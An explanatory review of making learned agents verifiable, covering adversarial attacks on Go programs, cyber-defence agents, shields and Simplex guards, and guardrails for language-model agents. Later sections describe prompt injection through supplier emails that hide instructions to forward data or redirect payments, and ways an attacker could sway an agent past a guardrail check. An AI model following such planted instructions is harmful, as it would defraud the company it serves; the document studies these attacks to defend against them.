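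In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences: training the program on hand-made examples of the attack, training it through repeated rounds against new adversaries, and changing the design of the network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood freshly trained adversaries. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the old one.

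There is no reason to expect a deterministic tree copied from such a network to be safer. It may inherit the expert's blind spots and add its own, as the 31-node Pong tree did. Its advantage is that a verifier may be able to find these blind spots before an opponent does.

### Defending a computer network

The CAGE challenges are public competitions to build agents that defend simulated computer networks. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes the first two, which use a small company network, and the third, which uses a network of drones. The second challenge, CAGE 2, has 13 machines, including a critical server that the attacker tries to disrupt. The defender can analyse a machine, set up decoys, remove malicious software or restore the machine to a clean state. Each turn, it loses 0.1 or 1 point for each machine the attacker controls, depending on the machine,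 and 10 points if the attacker disrupts the critical server. It also loses 1 point each time it restores a machine.

Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees*, built a partly symbolic defender for CAGE 2. A behaviour tree is a control structure that runs from the root at every time step and chooses its next branch according to whether earlier ones succeeded. Theirs works as follows:

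1. A neural network reads the last five observations and decides which of two known strategies the attacker is using. "BLine" heads straight for the critical server, and "Meander" takes over every machine it can on the way.
2. One of two other networks, each trained against one of those strategies, chooses what to do.
3. The tree runs the matching branch, which investigates, sets up a decoy or repairs a machine.

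A genetic algorithm found the tree's structure by playing a simplified game in which a firefighter contains a spreading fire. Its best tree scored the same in that game as one an expert wrote by hand.

The main test used an attacker that starts with Meander and switches to BLine at a random moment. The behaviour tree averaged −19.56 over 1,000 episodes, while CardiffUni, the learned defender that won the competition, averaged −32.03. A version of the tree that received notice of each switch from the simulator scored −17.84, so the network that detects switches worked almost as well as perfect detection.

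This is a clear improvement, but the symbolic structure probably didn't cause it. CardiffUni identifies the attacker's strategy only once, at the start. A purely neural defender with the behaviour tree's switch detector might have improved just as much, but Potteiger and colleagues didn't test one. Against attackers that never switched, the behaviour tree did slightly worse than CardiffUni.

They also did not prove any property of the agent. The tree makes it easy to follow which branch is running, and an engineer could prove, for instance, that the agent never repairs a machine unless the controller has chosen repair. But neural networks make that choice, so the proof would be little help in judging whether the repair was a good idea. A follow-up paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2024), says these agents need monitoring at every time step and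 adds a monitor for unexpected behaviour. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026) continues the work by trying to learn the attacker's policy from what the defender sees.

All of these attackers followed scripts. Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026), in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, trained attackers specifically to beat two learned defenders, CardiffUni and a version of KEEP. In some tests, the attackers also had two new abilities: flooding a machine with traffic, and a stealthy break-in that the defender's routine monitoring detects only 10% of the time instead of 95%. The scripted attackers never disrupted the critical server. These are the shares of time steps in which the trained ones did:

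| Defender | Attacker's abilities | Trained on the standard reward | Trained on a step-by-step reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CardiffUni | Original | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| CardiffUni | Both new ones added | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| KEEP | Original | 0 | 0 |
| KEEP | Both new ones added | 0.15 | 0.63 |

The first row is the most worrying, because that attacker had no new abilities and still disrupted the server two thirds of the time. An attacker trained with the standard reward hardly ever succeeded, which misleadingly made CardiffUni look almost secure. For the stronger attacker, a hand-written behaviour tree tracked the stages of an intrusion, and the attacker earned rewards for each one.

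Potteiger and colleagues then retrained KEEP against the strong attackers. When the attacker had both new abilities, its success fell from 0.63 to 0, and KEEP's average score rose from −894 to −40. When it had only the stealthy break-in, its success fell from 0.71 to 0.08. Retraining lowered KEEP's score by a few points against the scripted attackers. But they didn't test the retrained KEEP against a newly trained attacker, a test that every defence in Go had failed. The 2024 behaviour tree hasn't been tested against a trained attacker either, and it relies on the same kind of specialised policies as CardiffUni.

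### Hand-written rules in a team of defenders

CAGE 4 is the multi-agent version, in which each agent defends part of a larger network. Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues designed it to test multi-agent learning, as they explain in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*. Yet *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports that KEEP, the best entry not based on heuristics, finished fifth, so the four entries above it must have used heuristics, at least in part.

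Rule-based agents don't always beat learned ones. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) reports that, in an earlier challenge, a learned baseline clearly beat a rule that could only restore machines. The order of the best entries in CAGE 4 is also uncertain. The top two were less than 5 points apart, and Rice and colleagues estimate that KEEP's average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6 points.

They also found that a replacement agent can lose points in this simulator if its code doesn't check whether the agent is busy. Actions take several steps, and the simulator silently discards any order given before the agent has finished. The team still loses a point if the discarded order was to restore a machine. The code around KEEP's network makes this check before requesting an action. Switching off the check lowered KEEP's score by about 100 points, more than half of its original loss.

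A hand-written rule was affected more. It picked the right machine to restore 65% of the time, compared with 46% for KEEP, but scored 333 points worse, almost entirely because of the penalty for discarded orders. When the rule was applied only once agents were free, there was no clear difference between the two. An engineer who copies only the network into a tree, without the check that agents are free, could mistake the resulting loss for a weakness of symbolic agents.

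### Who benefits from a readable policy?

An attacker who obtains a copy of a small tree can read it, just as an auditor can. If the robot at the loading gate releases a parcel whenever its face-matching score is above 0.9, the attacker knows what score to aim for. For a larger tree, the attacker can use the same solver as the auditor and may find a weakness within seconds, as Z3 did with the Pong tree.

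Keeping a neural policy unreadable is weak protection, since the attackers in the CAGE 2 experiments learned by playing against the defenders, without reading their weights. Each training run used 12,500 episodes, which would be hard to hide on a real company network but is easy to run in a simulator with a copy of the defender. A readable policy mainly saves the attacker this training.

The defender saves the same effort and can act first, searching for weaknesses and repairing them before the agent goes into service. This works only for weaknesses that the specification covers. If the specification covers only stolen parcels, an attacker may still find a way to delay deliveries.

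It is safest to assume that an attacker already knows a security-critical agent's policy. The guard who tosses a fair coin remains secure under this assumption because only the result of each toss has to stay secret. A deterministic tree remains secure only if its guarantee holds against every action the attacker could take.

### Partners that expect the old agent

At the crossing, "A goes first" is a private convention, a habit that works only because both robots learned it together. A different training run might have produced "B goes first", which would have worked almost as well.

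How well an agent does with unfamiliar partners can depend heavily on such habits. In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues studied Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and rely on a limited number of hints. Agents that scored close to the maximum with their training partners did far worse with agents from separate runs of the same algorithm, because each pair had developed its own meanings for the hints. Micah Carroll and colleagues had found a similar problem in the game Overcooked in 2019, when agents trained with copies of themselves had to work with people.

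A symbolic copy is partly familiar to its teammates because it imitates an agent they already work with, so it should preserve most conventions. When Milani and colleagues placed single decision trees among experts, the trees usually kept more than three quarters of the original performance. But the remaining errors may occur where conventions matter most, as they did in Farooq and Iqbal's drone teams.

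A symbolic agent that engineers write by hand or train directly from reward does not imitate an expert, so it is more likely to act in ways that are unfamiliar to its partners. In Takeaway, hand-ranked arguments beat extracted ones, but they controlled every taker on the team. If a symbolic taker had played alongside two learned takers, the extracted ranking might have worked better.

Sometimes the missing convention is simple enough to write down. Rice and colleagues made the attacker much more aggressive and added a supervisor to two learned defence teams, KEEP and H-MARL. The supervisor was a rule that could see which machines the attacker controlled and ordered the agents to restore them. At first it gave orders at any time, and KEEP carried out only 60% of them and H-MARL 36%. The supervisor recovered 49% of the extra damage for KEEP and only 14% for H-MARL, which made H-MARL seem much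 harder to direct.

When the supervisor waited until an agent was free, both teams carried out 99% of its orders, and it recovered 67% of the damage for KEEP and 59% for H-MARL. Neither team had to be retrained, and the supervisor only needed to know when an agent could accept an order.

An engineer can look for such conventions before replacing an agent by recording what its teammates do just before and after each of its actions. If B always waits when A reaches the crossing, the engineer can make "A goes first" an explicit rule in A's tree or include it in a contract. If a convention is too subtle to write down, the engineer can train the tree alongside the teammates it will have, or retrain the teammates alongside the tree. Retraining the teammates changes their policies, so the engineer then has to recheck any earlier evidence about them.

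## When is it better to guard an agent than to replace it?

Replacing a network with a tree discards the network's test record, and the tree may perform worse. Guarding avoids this by keeping the network in service, and engineers need to verify only the component that can override it.

### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers developed this idea in the 1990s so that they could upgrade the software of a running plant without having to trust the new version. Their design, the Simplex architecture, has three parts:

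- The advanced controller performs well, but nobody has verified it. Today it is often a neural network.
- The baseline controller is simpler and usually slower at the task, but engineers have proved that it is safe.
- The decision module checks the state at every step and determines which of the two controls the system.

The hard part is the switching rule. The module has to switch while the baseline controller can still recover. Because robots and aircraft have momentum, switching only when the next state would be unsafe may be too late. For example, if a loaded warehouse robot rolls two cells after braking, the module must take over while at least two free cells remain between the robot and an occupied crossing.

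Guarding a learned controller limits what it may do but, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, does not make it verifiable. The engineer still has to prove in advance that the baseline controller keeps the system safe starting from any state in which it might take over, which is difficult for systems with nonlinear motion.

### Computing a shield

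A shield doesn't need a hand-designed baseline controller. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes the shield from a safety specification and a coarse model of the environment. The model may leave out details, but it must allow everything that can happen in the real environment. The algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move, and it finds the states from which the agent can stay safe forever.

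Suppose a robot is heading for an occupied crossing at a speed of 0, 1 or 2 cells per turn. At the start of each turn it can change its speed by at most 1, and then it moves. The algorithm works backwards:

1. Mark every state in which the robot has entered the crossing.
2. Mark every state from which all the robot's actions lead to a marked state. A robot one cell away at speed 2 can only slow to speed 1, which still takes it into the crossing.
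3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new. In this example, that happens in the next round.

The shield allows only actions that lead to unmarked states. A robot three cells away at speed 1 may brake or keep its speed, but not accelerate. Accelerating would not cause a collision this turn, but it would leave the robot one cell away at speed 2, which is a marked state.

The shield can give the network a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the network's choice if it is unsafe. In both versions, the agent can follow any policy that is safe in the model, whereas Simplex hands control to one baseline controller.

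A shield can also protect the agent during training. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this in a grid world where an adversary tries to catch the agent. The shield was designed for worst-case behavior by the adversary. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid being caught. This approach suits security-critical agents, as long as the shield's model includes everything the adversary can do.

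### Black-box Simplex

Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS* (2025), remove the need to verify the baseline controller. Their system checks a complete plan at every step:

1. The advanced controller proposes the next command for each agent.
2. The baseline controller adds further commands that should bring all the agents to safety, such as braking.
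3. The decision module simulates this plan. If the agents stay safe throughout, and would stay safe if they repeated the last command forever, the module stores the plan and the agents carry out its first command.
4. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the agents carry out the next command of the last stored plan.

The system starts with a plan known to be safe, such as leaving every robot parked, and the module only ever replaces one safe plan with another. The agents therefore always have a safe plan, even if both controllers are faulty. Sheikhi and colleagues also prove that the advanced controller keeps full control if it always leaves a way to safety and the other two components never miss a safe plan.

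They tested this on simulated robots that start on a circle and have to reach the opposite side. At first, a single conflict made the whole team switch to the stored plan. They then added command blending, in which the module switches one robot at a time until the combined plan is safe. These are the average shares of robots that reached their targets:

| Robots | Whole team switches | Command blending |
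|---|---|---|
| 11 | 42% | 100% |
| 12 | 8% | 99% |
| 13 | 0% | 94% |
| 14 | 0% | 88% |
| 15 | 0% | 80% |
| 16 | 0% | 59% |

Without blending, the larger teams repeatedly set off for their targets and then retreated. A guard can therefore keep a team perfectly safe while preventing it from doing its job. The exact percentages in the middle column are less certain. The paper says each test had 20 runs, but its averages and spreads for 11 and 12 robots exactly match 12 runs in which either every robot arrived or none did. With 12 runs, the 8% would be a single successful run.

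The second test used simulated F-16 aircraft that fly towards the centre of a circle. The baseline controller was a set of neural networks based on ACAS Xu, which was designed for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. With the decision module set to a minimum of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while the guarded aircraft stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart. The guard also allowed more direct routes. Four aircraft were safe either way, but the networks alone kept them 5,342 feet apart, compared with 1,600 feet under the guard.

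The checks could be too slow for real flight. The aircraft received a new command every two seconds, and a laptop simulated one aircraft 55 times faster than real time. In two seconds, it could simulate 110 seconds of flight for one aircraft, or about seven seconds each for 15 aircraft simulated one after another. Crossing the largest circle takes nearly two minutes, so a real system would probably need to run many simulations in parallel.

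*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) gives further evidence for keeping a backup plan. Without a guard, its ten learned driving policies caused 2.2 to 2.8 collisions per kilometre. Among the guards that ran separately on each vehicle, only those with a backup manoeuvre prevented every collision, including on a map the policies had not trained on.

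### One shield or one for each agent

A central shield takes in the state of the whole team and can allow any safe combination of actions. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) found that it did not stop agents from learning, but it was not feasible for their four-agent tasks. They therefore also built factored shields, each protecting whichever agents are in its part of the environment. In four grid worlds, these guaranteed zero collisions, and the agents earned about as much reward as with a central shield or no shield. In one of the four-agent tasks, however, an unshielded team earned more reward but had more collisions.

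Factored shields still have to coordinate the agents in their area. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) instead gives each agent its own shield, which works without communication. The paper's main example is a line of cars that must stay less than 200 metres apart without colliding.

A car in the middle can brake for the car in front, but it can't stop the car behind from hitting it. In the model, a collision brings both cars to a halt, and the damaged car can no longer control its distance to the one ahead. If the car behind may do anything, no shield for the middle car can guarantee safety. A contract solves this by letting each car assume that the one behind will not hit it, which the shield on the car behind enforces.

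Separate shields are also much faster to compute than a central one. After 12 hours, the computation of a central shield for three cars was less than 3% complete. When the maximum distance was cut to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For a line of ten cars and the full 200 metres, Brorholt and colleagues computed one shield in 6.5 seconds and used it for all nine controlled cars.

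The shielded cars had no violations in testing. Their best policy had a cost of 26,435, or an average gap of about 29 metres. The best unshielded policy had a cost of 16,854, or about 19 metres, but it drove so close that it risked a crash. Unshielded training was also unreliable, and many policies still had costs above 100,000 at the end, mainly because of penalties for safety violations.

In a simulated chemical plant with ten production units, the shielded agents also had a lower cost, 172 compared with 291 for the best unshielded agents. But they learned by a different method, one agent at a time, so the shield may not explain the whole difference.

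Adalat and colleagues tested contracts in which agents depend on one another's promises. In three of their six tasks, including a simulated warehouse, no set of separate shields could enforce the requirement without contracts. In one of these three tasks, two agents stand on plates to hold doors open for a third, which must always have a way back. Without a promise from the other two, the third agent can never safely enter a doorway. The contract requires the two agents to stay on their plates until the third reaches the goal.

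In the other three tasks, separate shields were possible without contracts, but adding contracts raised the team's reward close to that of a centrally controlled team. The paper shows rewards only as curves from three runs per setting, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The algorithm also has to search for contracts. For the warehouse, it considered 1,369 combinations of promises and could certify only 16 as safe.

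### How guarding compares with replacing

A proof about a guard holds whatever the network does, so it remains valid if engineers retrain the network or an attacker tampers with it. But these guards cover only safety properties. They can stop a robot from entering an occupied crossing, but they can't make it deliver a shelf, and they can't detect secret signals in the timing of its moves. With a symbolic agent, an engineer can try to prove that deliveries happen, or check its inputs for possible leaks.

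Guarding usually preserves more of the learned performance because the guard changes only the actions that fail its safety check. This advantage disappears if the guard intervenes too often, as it did with the robots on the circle. Replacement doesn't always lower performance. In Ingolstadt, HYDRAVIPER's trees produced shorter traffic queues than the networks did. The studies of guarding and replacement used different tasks, so their results don't show which approach generally performs better.

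A decision tree needs only a few comparisons per action, whereas a guarded agent has to run both the network and the guard. A shield computed in advance adds little computation, but checking plans while the system runs can be slow. In the study of connected vehicles, a central guard prevented all collisions but took 80.6 milliseconds per step.

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) points out that the number of constraints in such a central guard grows with the square of the team's size. A team of 100 robots, for example, has 4,950 pairs to keep apart. The paper instead uses the guard only in training and teaches the agents to act safely without it. The remaining risk has a proven limit for simple models of motion, but nothing overrides an agent's mistakes once it is in service.

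If the model is correct and the agent starts in a safe state, a shield always has at least one safe action available. But if the model doesn't account for a wet floor, a robot can slip into a state where the model contains no safe action. The shield can detect this, raise an alarm and use a default action such as braking, although that may not be safe either. A decision tree takes the action at the leaf it reaches and gives no sign that the proof no longer applies, unless engineers add a separate monitor.

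Guarding does little to help a person understand the agent's ordinary decisions. An auditor can read the specification and see when the guard intervened, but the network still determines which aisle the robot takes and which shelf it fetches first. If a small decision tree replaces the network, the auditor can read the rules behind those decisions too.

Guarding is better for a warehouse robot that has learned to avoid congestion among hundreds of others. Its skill is hard to reproduce in a small tree, its safety requirement is simple, and the robot can usually stop safely. Replacement is better for the robot that releases parcels at the loading gate. A few rules can cover its whole task, so replacing it would lose little performance, and an auditor may need to know why it released a particular parcel.

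### What a guard still depends on

A shield needs an environment model and a specification, just as a proof about a tree does. If the model omits the forklifts in the shortcut, the shield will let the robot go that way. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) say that engineers seldom know the safety-relevant behaviour of the environment as exactly as shielding methods usually assume. Their shield accepts a range of probabilities for each outcome, which engineers can estimate from samples. The guarantee holds for every probability in the range, but it depends on the samples being representative.

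A guard can also hide faults in the network. A robot that tries to enter an occupied crossing every day will have a perfect safety record as long as the guard works. Engineers should record every intervention and investigate frequent ones, which show where the network would fail without the guard.

A verified tree can also serve as the baseline controller in a Simplex system. Suppose an engineer extracts a tree that is provably safe but would halve the number of shelves delivered if it replaced the network. As the baseline controller, it would take control only when the network's next move could leave the tree without a safe way to continue.

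## Can language-model agents be replaced by symbolic ones?

A decision tree can replace a warehouse robot's neural network because the robot observes a few numbers and chooses from a short list of actions. A language model, by contrast, continues text, and engineers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a mailbox or a payment system. The model writes a tool call, for example a request to pay 400 into a certain account, and ordinary software carries it out.

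The extraction methods for trained controllers don't carry over directly to language-model agents. A decision tree tests named features, but an email is open text, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰ sequences of 50 words. Each leaf of a tree holds one of a few actions, while a language model can write any reply. VIPER weights mistakes by a Q-function or by action probabilities. A language model has no Q-function, and its probabilities are a poor substitute, because many wordings mean the same thing and an improbable reply can still be a good one. Fidelity is also a poor measure for these agents, because two agents can choose different words and both be right.

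A language model also gets a new task with each request, while a controller learns only one, so a symbolic copy of the model fitted to last week's requests may be useless today.

### Three roles in one pipeline

Suppose a company uses three language-model agents to handle its suppliers' bills. The reader opens each email and notes the supplier, order number, amount and bank account. The planner decides what to do next, such as looking up the order, asking the supplier a question or requesting a payment. The approver releases the money or refuses the payment.

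The approver is easy to replace because the company already has rules for it:

```
approve the payment if
    the supplier is on the approved list
    and the account is the one on file for that supplier
    and the amount is no more than what is still unpaid on the order
    and the amount is at most 5,000
otherwise: send it to a person
```

An engineer can write this program without an expert to imitate, and can prove that the company never pays more than an order is worth. The total paid starts at zero and every approval keeps it within the order's value, so this limit is an inductive invariant like the one in Pong. The proof assumes that the program handles one payment at a time. If two copies check the same unpaid balance at the same moment, both may approve a payment. Locking the order's record during each check prevents this.

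A symbolic program can't replace a language model that reads documents without losing most of what the model does. Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compiled AI* on 5,680 scanned invoices from hundreds of vendors. A program that searched for fixed text patterns got 20.3% of key fields, such as the invoice number, date and total, exactly right, while the language model Claude Opus 4.5 got 80.0%. The program did worst on amounts of money (9.2%) and customer names (10.1%), which take many forms and are hard to recognise without understanding the text around them.

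Even 80% is low for a payment system. If errors were independent, three given fields would all be correct on only about half of invoices. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but the approver still shouldn't trust what the reader reports. The company could also change the input instead of the agent by asking suppliers to fill in a form, which a program can read, though some suppliers will keep sending emails.

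The planner falls in between. Most messages are bills, reminders or credit notes, and a short program can specify what to do with each. But the program won't have a rule for, for example, a message in which a supplier says that half a delivery was damaged and offers a discount on next month's order.

### Programs written by a language model

Engineers can have a language model write a program that then runs without it. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, did this for text-based games at Google DeepMind. Their method repeats three steps:

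1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and fairly cheap model, writes or revises a program that chooses moves.
2. The program plays. It scores 0 if it makes an illegal move, and otherwise between 0.5 and 1, depending on its reward.
3. The search picks a version to revise next, usually a promising one but sometimes a less successful one, and returns the errors to the model.

After 89 rounds on average, the programs earned a mean reward of 0.870 on 16 one-player games. GPT-5.2, a much larger model that used extended reasoning for every move, earned 0.844. The two performed about equally, since the programs scored higher on three games, lower on five and the same on eight, and the larger model played each game only five times. But the large models' games cost about $640, while running the programs cost almost nothing.

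Lou and colleagues left out nine games in which players write free text, so the experiment doesn't cover what makes the mail reader hard to replace. They also didn't try complete programs for two-player games, which they consider much harder because the program has to reason about an opponent.

In a separate test, the model wrote only a checker that rejects illegal moves, and a language model kept choosing the moves. The agents made no illegal moves in any of 145 games. This is good evidence but not proof, because each test covered about 10,000 moves per game, and an error rate of up to about 0.03% would be compatible with the result.

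Newer models can write programs for much longer tasks. Gallego (2026), in *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax*, used coding agents based on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Craftax is a survival game with nine floors and up to 100,000 actions, in which the player sees only its surroundings. The result depended heavily on the feedback the coding agents received. These are the shares of 2,048 new game worlds in which the program reached the last floor:

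| Feedback added at each stage | Reached the last floor |
|---|---|
| Results of whole games | 0.29% |
| Success rate on each floor | 10.45% |
| Restarts from saved positions | 15.09% |
| Goals that can span several floors | 30.18% |
| Checks on the program's beliefs, and further revisions | 50.49% |

Results on single floors can be misleading. A routine that succeeds on a floor 90% of the time but leaves the player with a 20% chance of finishing the game will finish 18% of games, while one that succeeds 80% of the time and leaves a 50% chance will finish 40%. Gallego therefore judged most later changes by whether the program eventually reached the last floor. Some of the improvement came just from more work on the program. In a control run with the same budget but without the framework of goals, the program reached 21.78%, compared with 28.08% at the same stage of the main run.

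Gallego also handled changing tasks by separating the program's general skills from its strategy. The coding agents then wrote a compiler, an ordinary program that translates a new task into a new strategy without calling a language model. It can handle tasks such as "reach floor 1, return to the surface, collect six coal while keeping at least two, then reach floor 2". Gallego reports that compilers developed only on short tasks also worked on longer ones. But tasks must be written in a formal language and have at most eight stages, so a person or another system would still have to translate requests made by email.

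Programs can also score nearly as well as a language-model agent in a competitive game. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote programs to play 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors. In each of 20 iterations, it wrote a program to beat an equilibrium mixture of the earlier ones. The score was the average winnings against 43 hand-written opponents minus the worst loss to any of them. The best group of programs scored 122.1, and an agent that consulted a 27-billion-parameter language model scored 126.0. The programs' worst loss was 37.7, compared with 67.2 for the agent. However, none of the 43 opponents was designed to beat these programs, so the programs may be more exploitable than their worst loss suggests.

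All three experiments had a simulator that could score thousands of attempts. A company has no such simulator for its mail, and it can't test a half-finished program on real payments.

### Fixed workflows

Another approach is to write the order of steps as a program and call the language model only at marked points. In Trooskens and colleagues' system, a person describes the workflow in a structured file. A language model then writes short functions that fit into tested templates. The system checks the resulting code for security flaws and syntax errors, runs it, and compares its output with known answers before deploying it.

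For the invoices, the finished program controlled the workflow and called the model to extract each field:

| Method | Key fields correct | Line items correct | Time per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program without a model | 20.3% | 59.7% | 0.6 ms |
| Fixed workflow with model calls | 80.0% | 80.4% | 2.7 s |
| Model called directly | 80.0% | 74.5% | 6.3 s |

The workflow lost no accuracy on key fields and did better on line items. Its speed is less certain. The median time was 2.7 seconds, but retries on about a tenth of the invoices raised the mean to 10.3 seconds. Most of the researchers work for the company XY.AI Labs, so an independent test would be useful.

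They also give an example like the payment pipeline, in which an insurer decides whether to pay for a drug. The model reads the patient's notes and fills in four values. A program then approves the drug if the patient has type 2 diabetes, or if their body mass index (BMI) is at least 30 and an earlier treatment failed. Otherwise it refuses.

The specification requires the program to check that the BMI is between 10 and 100. The main program printed in the paper checks a blood-sugar value instead, which has no effect on the decision. Unless the extraction step includes the BMI check, a model that misreads a BMI of 27 as 270 could get the drug approved. A reviewer can spot the missing check by reading about 20 lines, which is an advantage over a language model that makes the whole decision. But the example also shows that a decision written as code can still be wrong.

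Some systems build such workflows from records of an agent's actions, which is closer to extraction. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) uses these records to replace an agent's routine work with fixed procedures. It estimates that an agent with limited freedom uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per task, a workflow with marked model calls uses 1,000 to 5,000, and a complete program uses none. *Auto* (2026) first measures how much of an agent's behaviour is regular enough to turn into a program. The original agent handles unfamiliar inputs, and the system adds these new examples to the next version. This resembles DAgger, except that the system must recognise unfamiliar situations itself.

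Fixing the plan also limits what an attacker can do. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as an email that tells the agent to forward the company's customer list. *PlanCompiler* (2026) has the model write one plan from a list of permitted steps, checks the plan's structure, and turns it into a program that never calls the planner again. If the model writes the plan before the system reads the email, the hidden instruction can't add a step. But *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that the instruction can still change the inputs to the planned steps. If the plan is "read the bill, look up the order, request payment", the email could still influence the amount and the account number.

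### Guardrails on tool calls

If the planner has to remain a language model, engineers can have a program check each tool call before it runs. These symbolic guardrails resemble the shields for learned controllers, but they usually check calls against company rules instead of a model of motion. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examines how many rules a program can enforce this way, using written policies for an airline's customer-service agent, a voice assistant in a car and an assistant for medical records.

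A program could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. Simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it, were enough for 88 of these. The other five needed more complex methods that track the order of actions or the flow of information.

They then ran the agents with and without guardrails. These are the results with GPT-5:

| Agent | Enforceable requirements | Runs that broke one without guardrails | Tasks completed without guardrails | Tasks completed with guardrails |
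|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

No run with guardrails broke a rule that the guardrails enforced. This follows from the design, since the same code defines a violation and blocks it. The increase in completed tasks is more informative, because the restrictions could have hindered the agents. The gains for the car and medical agents are statistically significant, but the airline agent's is not. Hong and colleagues think guardrails help because a blocked agent receives an error message and can try something else, instead of finishing with a wrong result.

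The medical figures need some caution because a language model wrote the policy and the researchers implemented only 23 of its 34 enforceable requirements. Without guardrails, the medical agent broke a rule in 62% of the runs where simulated users deliberately tried to make it do so.

A guardrail is also only as reliable as its inputs. The airline's cancellation tool checks who owns a ticket by comparing the owner's ID with a customer ID that the agent provides. If no other check ties that ID to the person who logged in, an attacker could pass by persuading the agent to enter the real owner's ID. The approver in the payment pipeline should therefore take the account on file from the company's own records, never from the reader.

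### Programs that come with a proof

Language models can also write the proof. *AlgoVeri* (2026) describes a verified program as code, a specification, and a proof that the code meets the specification. It tests models on classical algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean, systems that check such proofs mechanically. *SWE-Proof* (2026) and *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) study the same problem in real software.

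A model that writes proofs doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the proof checker rejects a wrong proof whoever wrote it. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) applies the same principle to a weaker check. It assumes the language model might write any program, so a program runs only if it passes a type check, which excludes certain errors, such as using a name where the program needs a number. The guarantee would hold even if an attacker had taken over the model.

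Model-written proofs should therefore reduce the work of verifying an agent, mainly for large programs. The approver's rules are short enough for a solver to check on its own. A program that plays Craftax would need many intermediate conditions like the invariant in Pong, and finding those by hand is slow. Proofs also have to change when programs do, so a company that revises its payment rules every month would save the most work.

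The work of writing the specification doesn't shrink in the same way. If one model writes both the code and the specification, it can make the same mistake in both. Suppose it takes "what is still unpaid on the order" to mean the order's full value. The program then pays a bill twice, and the proof still succeeds because the specification allows it. A specification can also require too little, as when a robot can satisfy it by never moving. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) is about failures in verified code from language models. Someone who understands the company's payments still has to read the specification.

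### Where the judgement goes

A sceptic can object that these methods only move the hard judgement into the specification or into the steps that still call the model.

Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 sets of tests for the safety and security of language-model agents. Of these, 61% had no written rules for the agent, and another 24% gave only vague goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe". The requirements that a program could not enforce included rules about tone, made-up information and common sense.

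Formal rules can also differ from what their authors meant. Sulc and Hellert (2025), in *Agentic System with Modal Logic for Autonomous Diagnostics*, built a team of agents that finds faults in a simulated particle accelerator. A language model picks a suspected fault from a fixed list, and logical rules can reject its explanation. The team found the right cause in all three test cases, though without a comparison system. One rule is supposed to state that a cooling fault and an amplifier fault are different events:

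□¬(cooling fault reported ∧ amplifier fault reported)

Here □ means "in every situation the agent considers possible". As written, the rule forbids both reports from being true at once, so if both parts failed, the agents could not accept the correct explanation.

Enforcing a rule can even do harm if applying it takes judgement. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) compares showing an agent a record of its progress with blocking actions that conflict with that record. Blocking helped an airline agent. In another test, where the system had to judge from free text whether a task was due, enforcing that judgement made results worse, and showing the record worked at least as well.

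The actions that can do serious damage are often few and easy to formalise. In the payment pipeline, they are paying money, changing a supplier's account details and sending information outside the company. The approver's rules cover payment. For a change of account, the company can require an employee to phone the supplier on the number already on file. It can restrict outgoing mail to fixed templates sent to addresses on file.

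Suppose an attacker poses as a real supplier and sends a bill with a new account number and a hidden instruction to pay at once. The reader may accept the email as genuine and the planner may follow the instruction, but the approver rejects the payment because the account isn't the one on file. If the attacker keeps the real account number and inflates the amount, the payment still goes to the real supplier and can't exceed the unpaid balance on the order. The approver doesn't need to detect the attack or understand the email to provide this protection.

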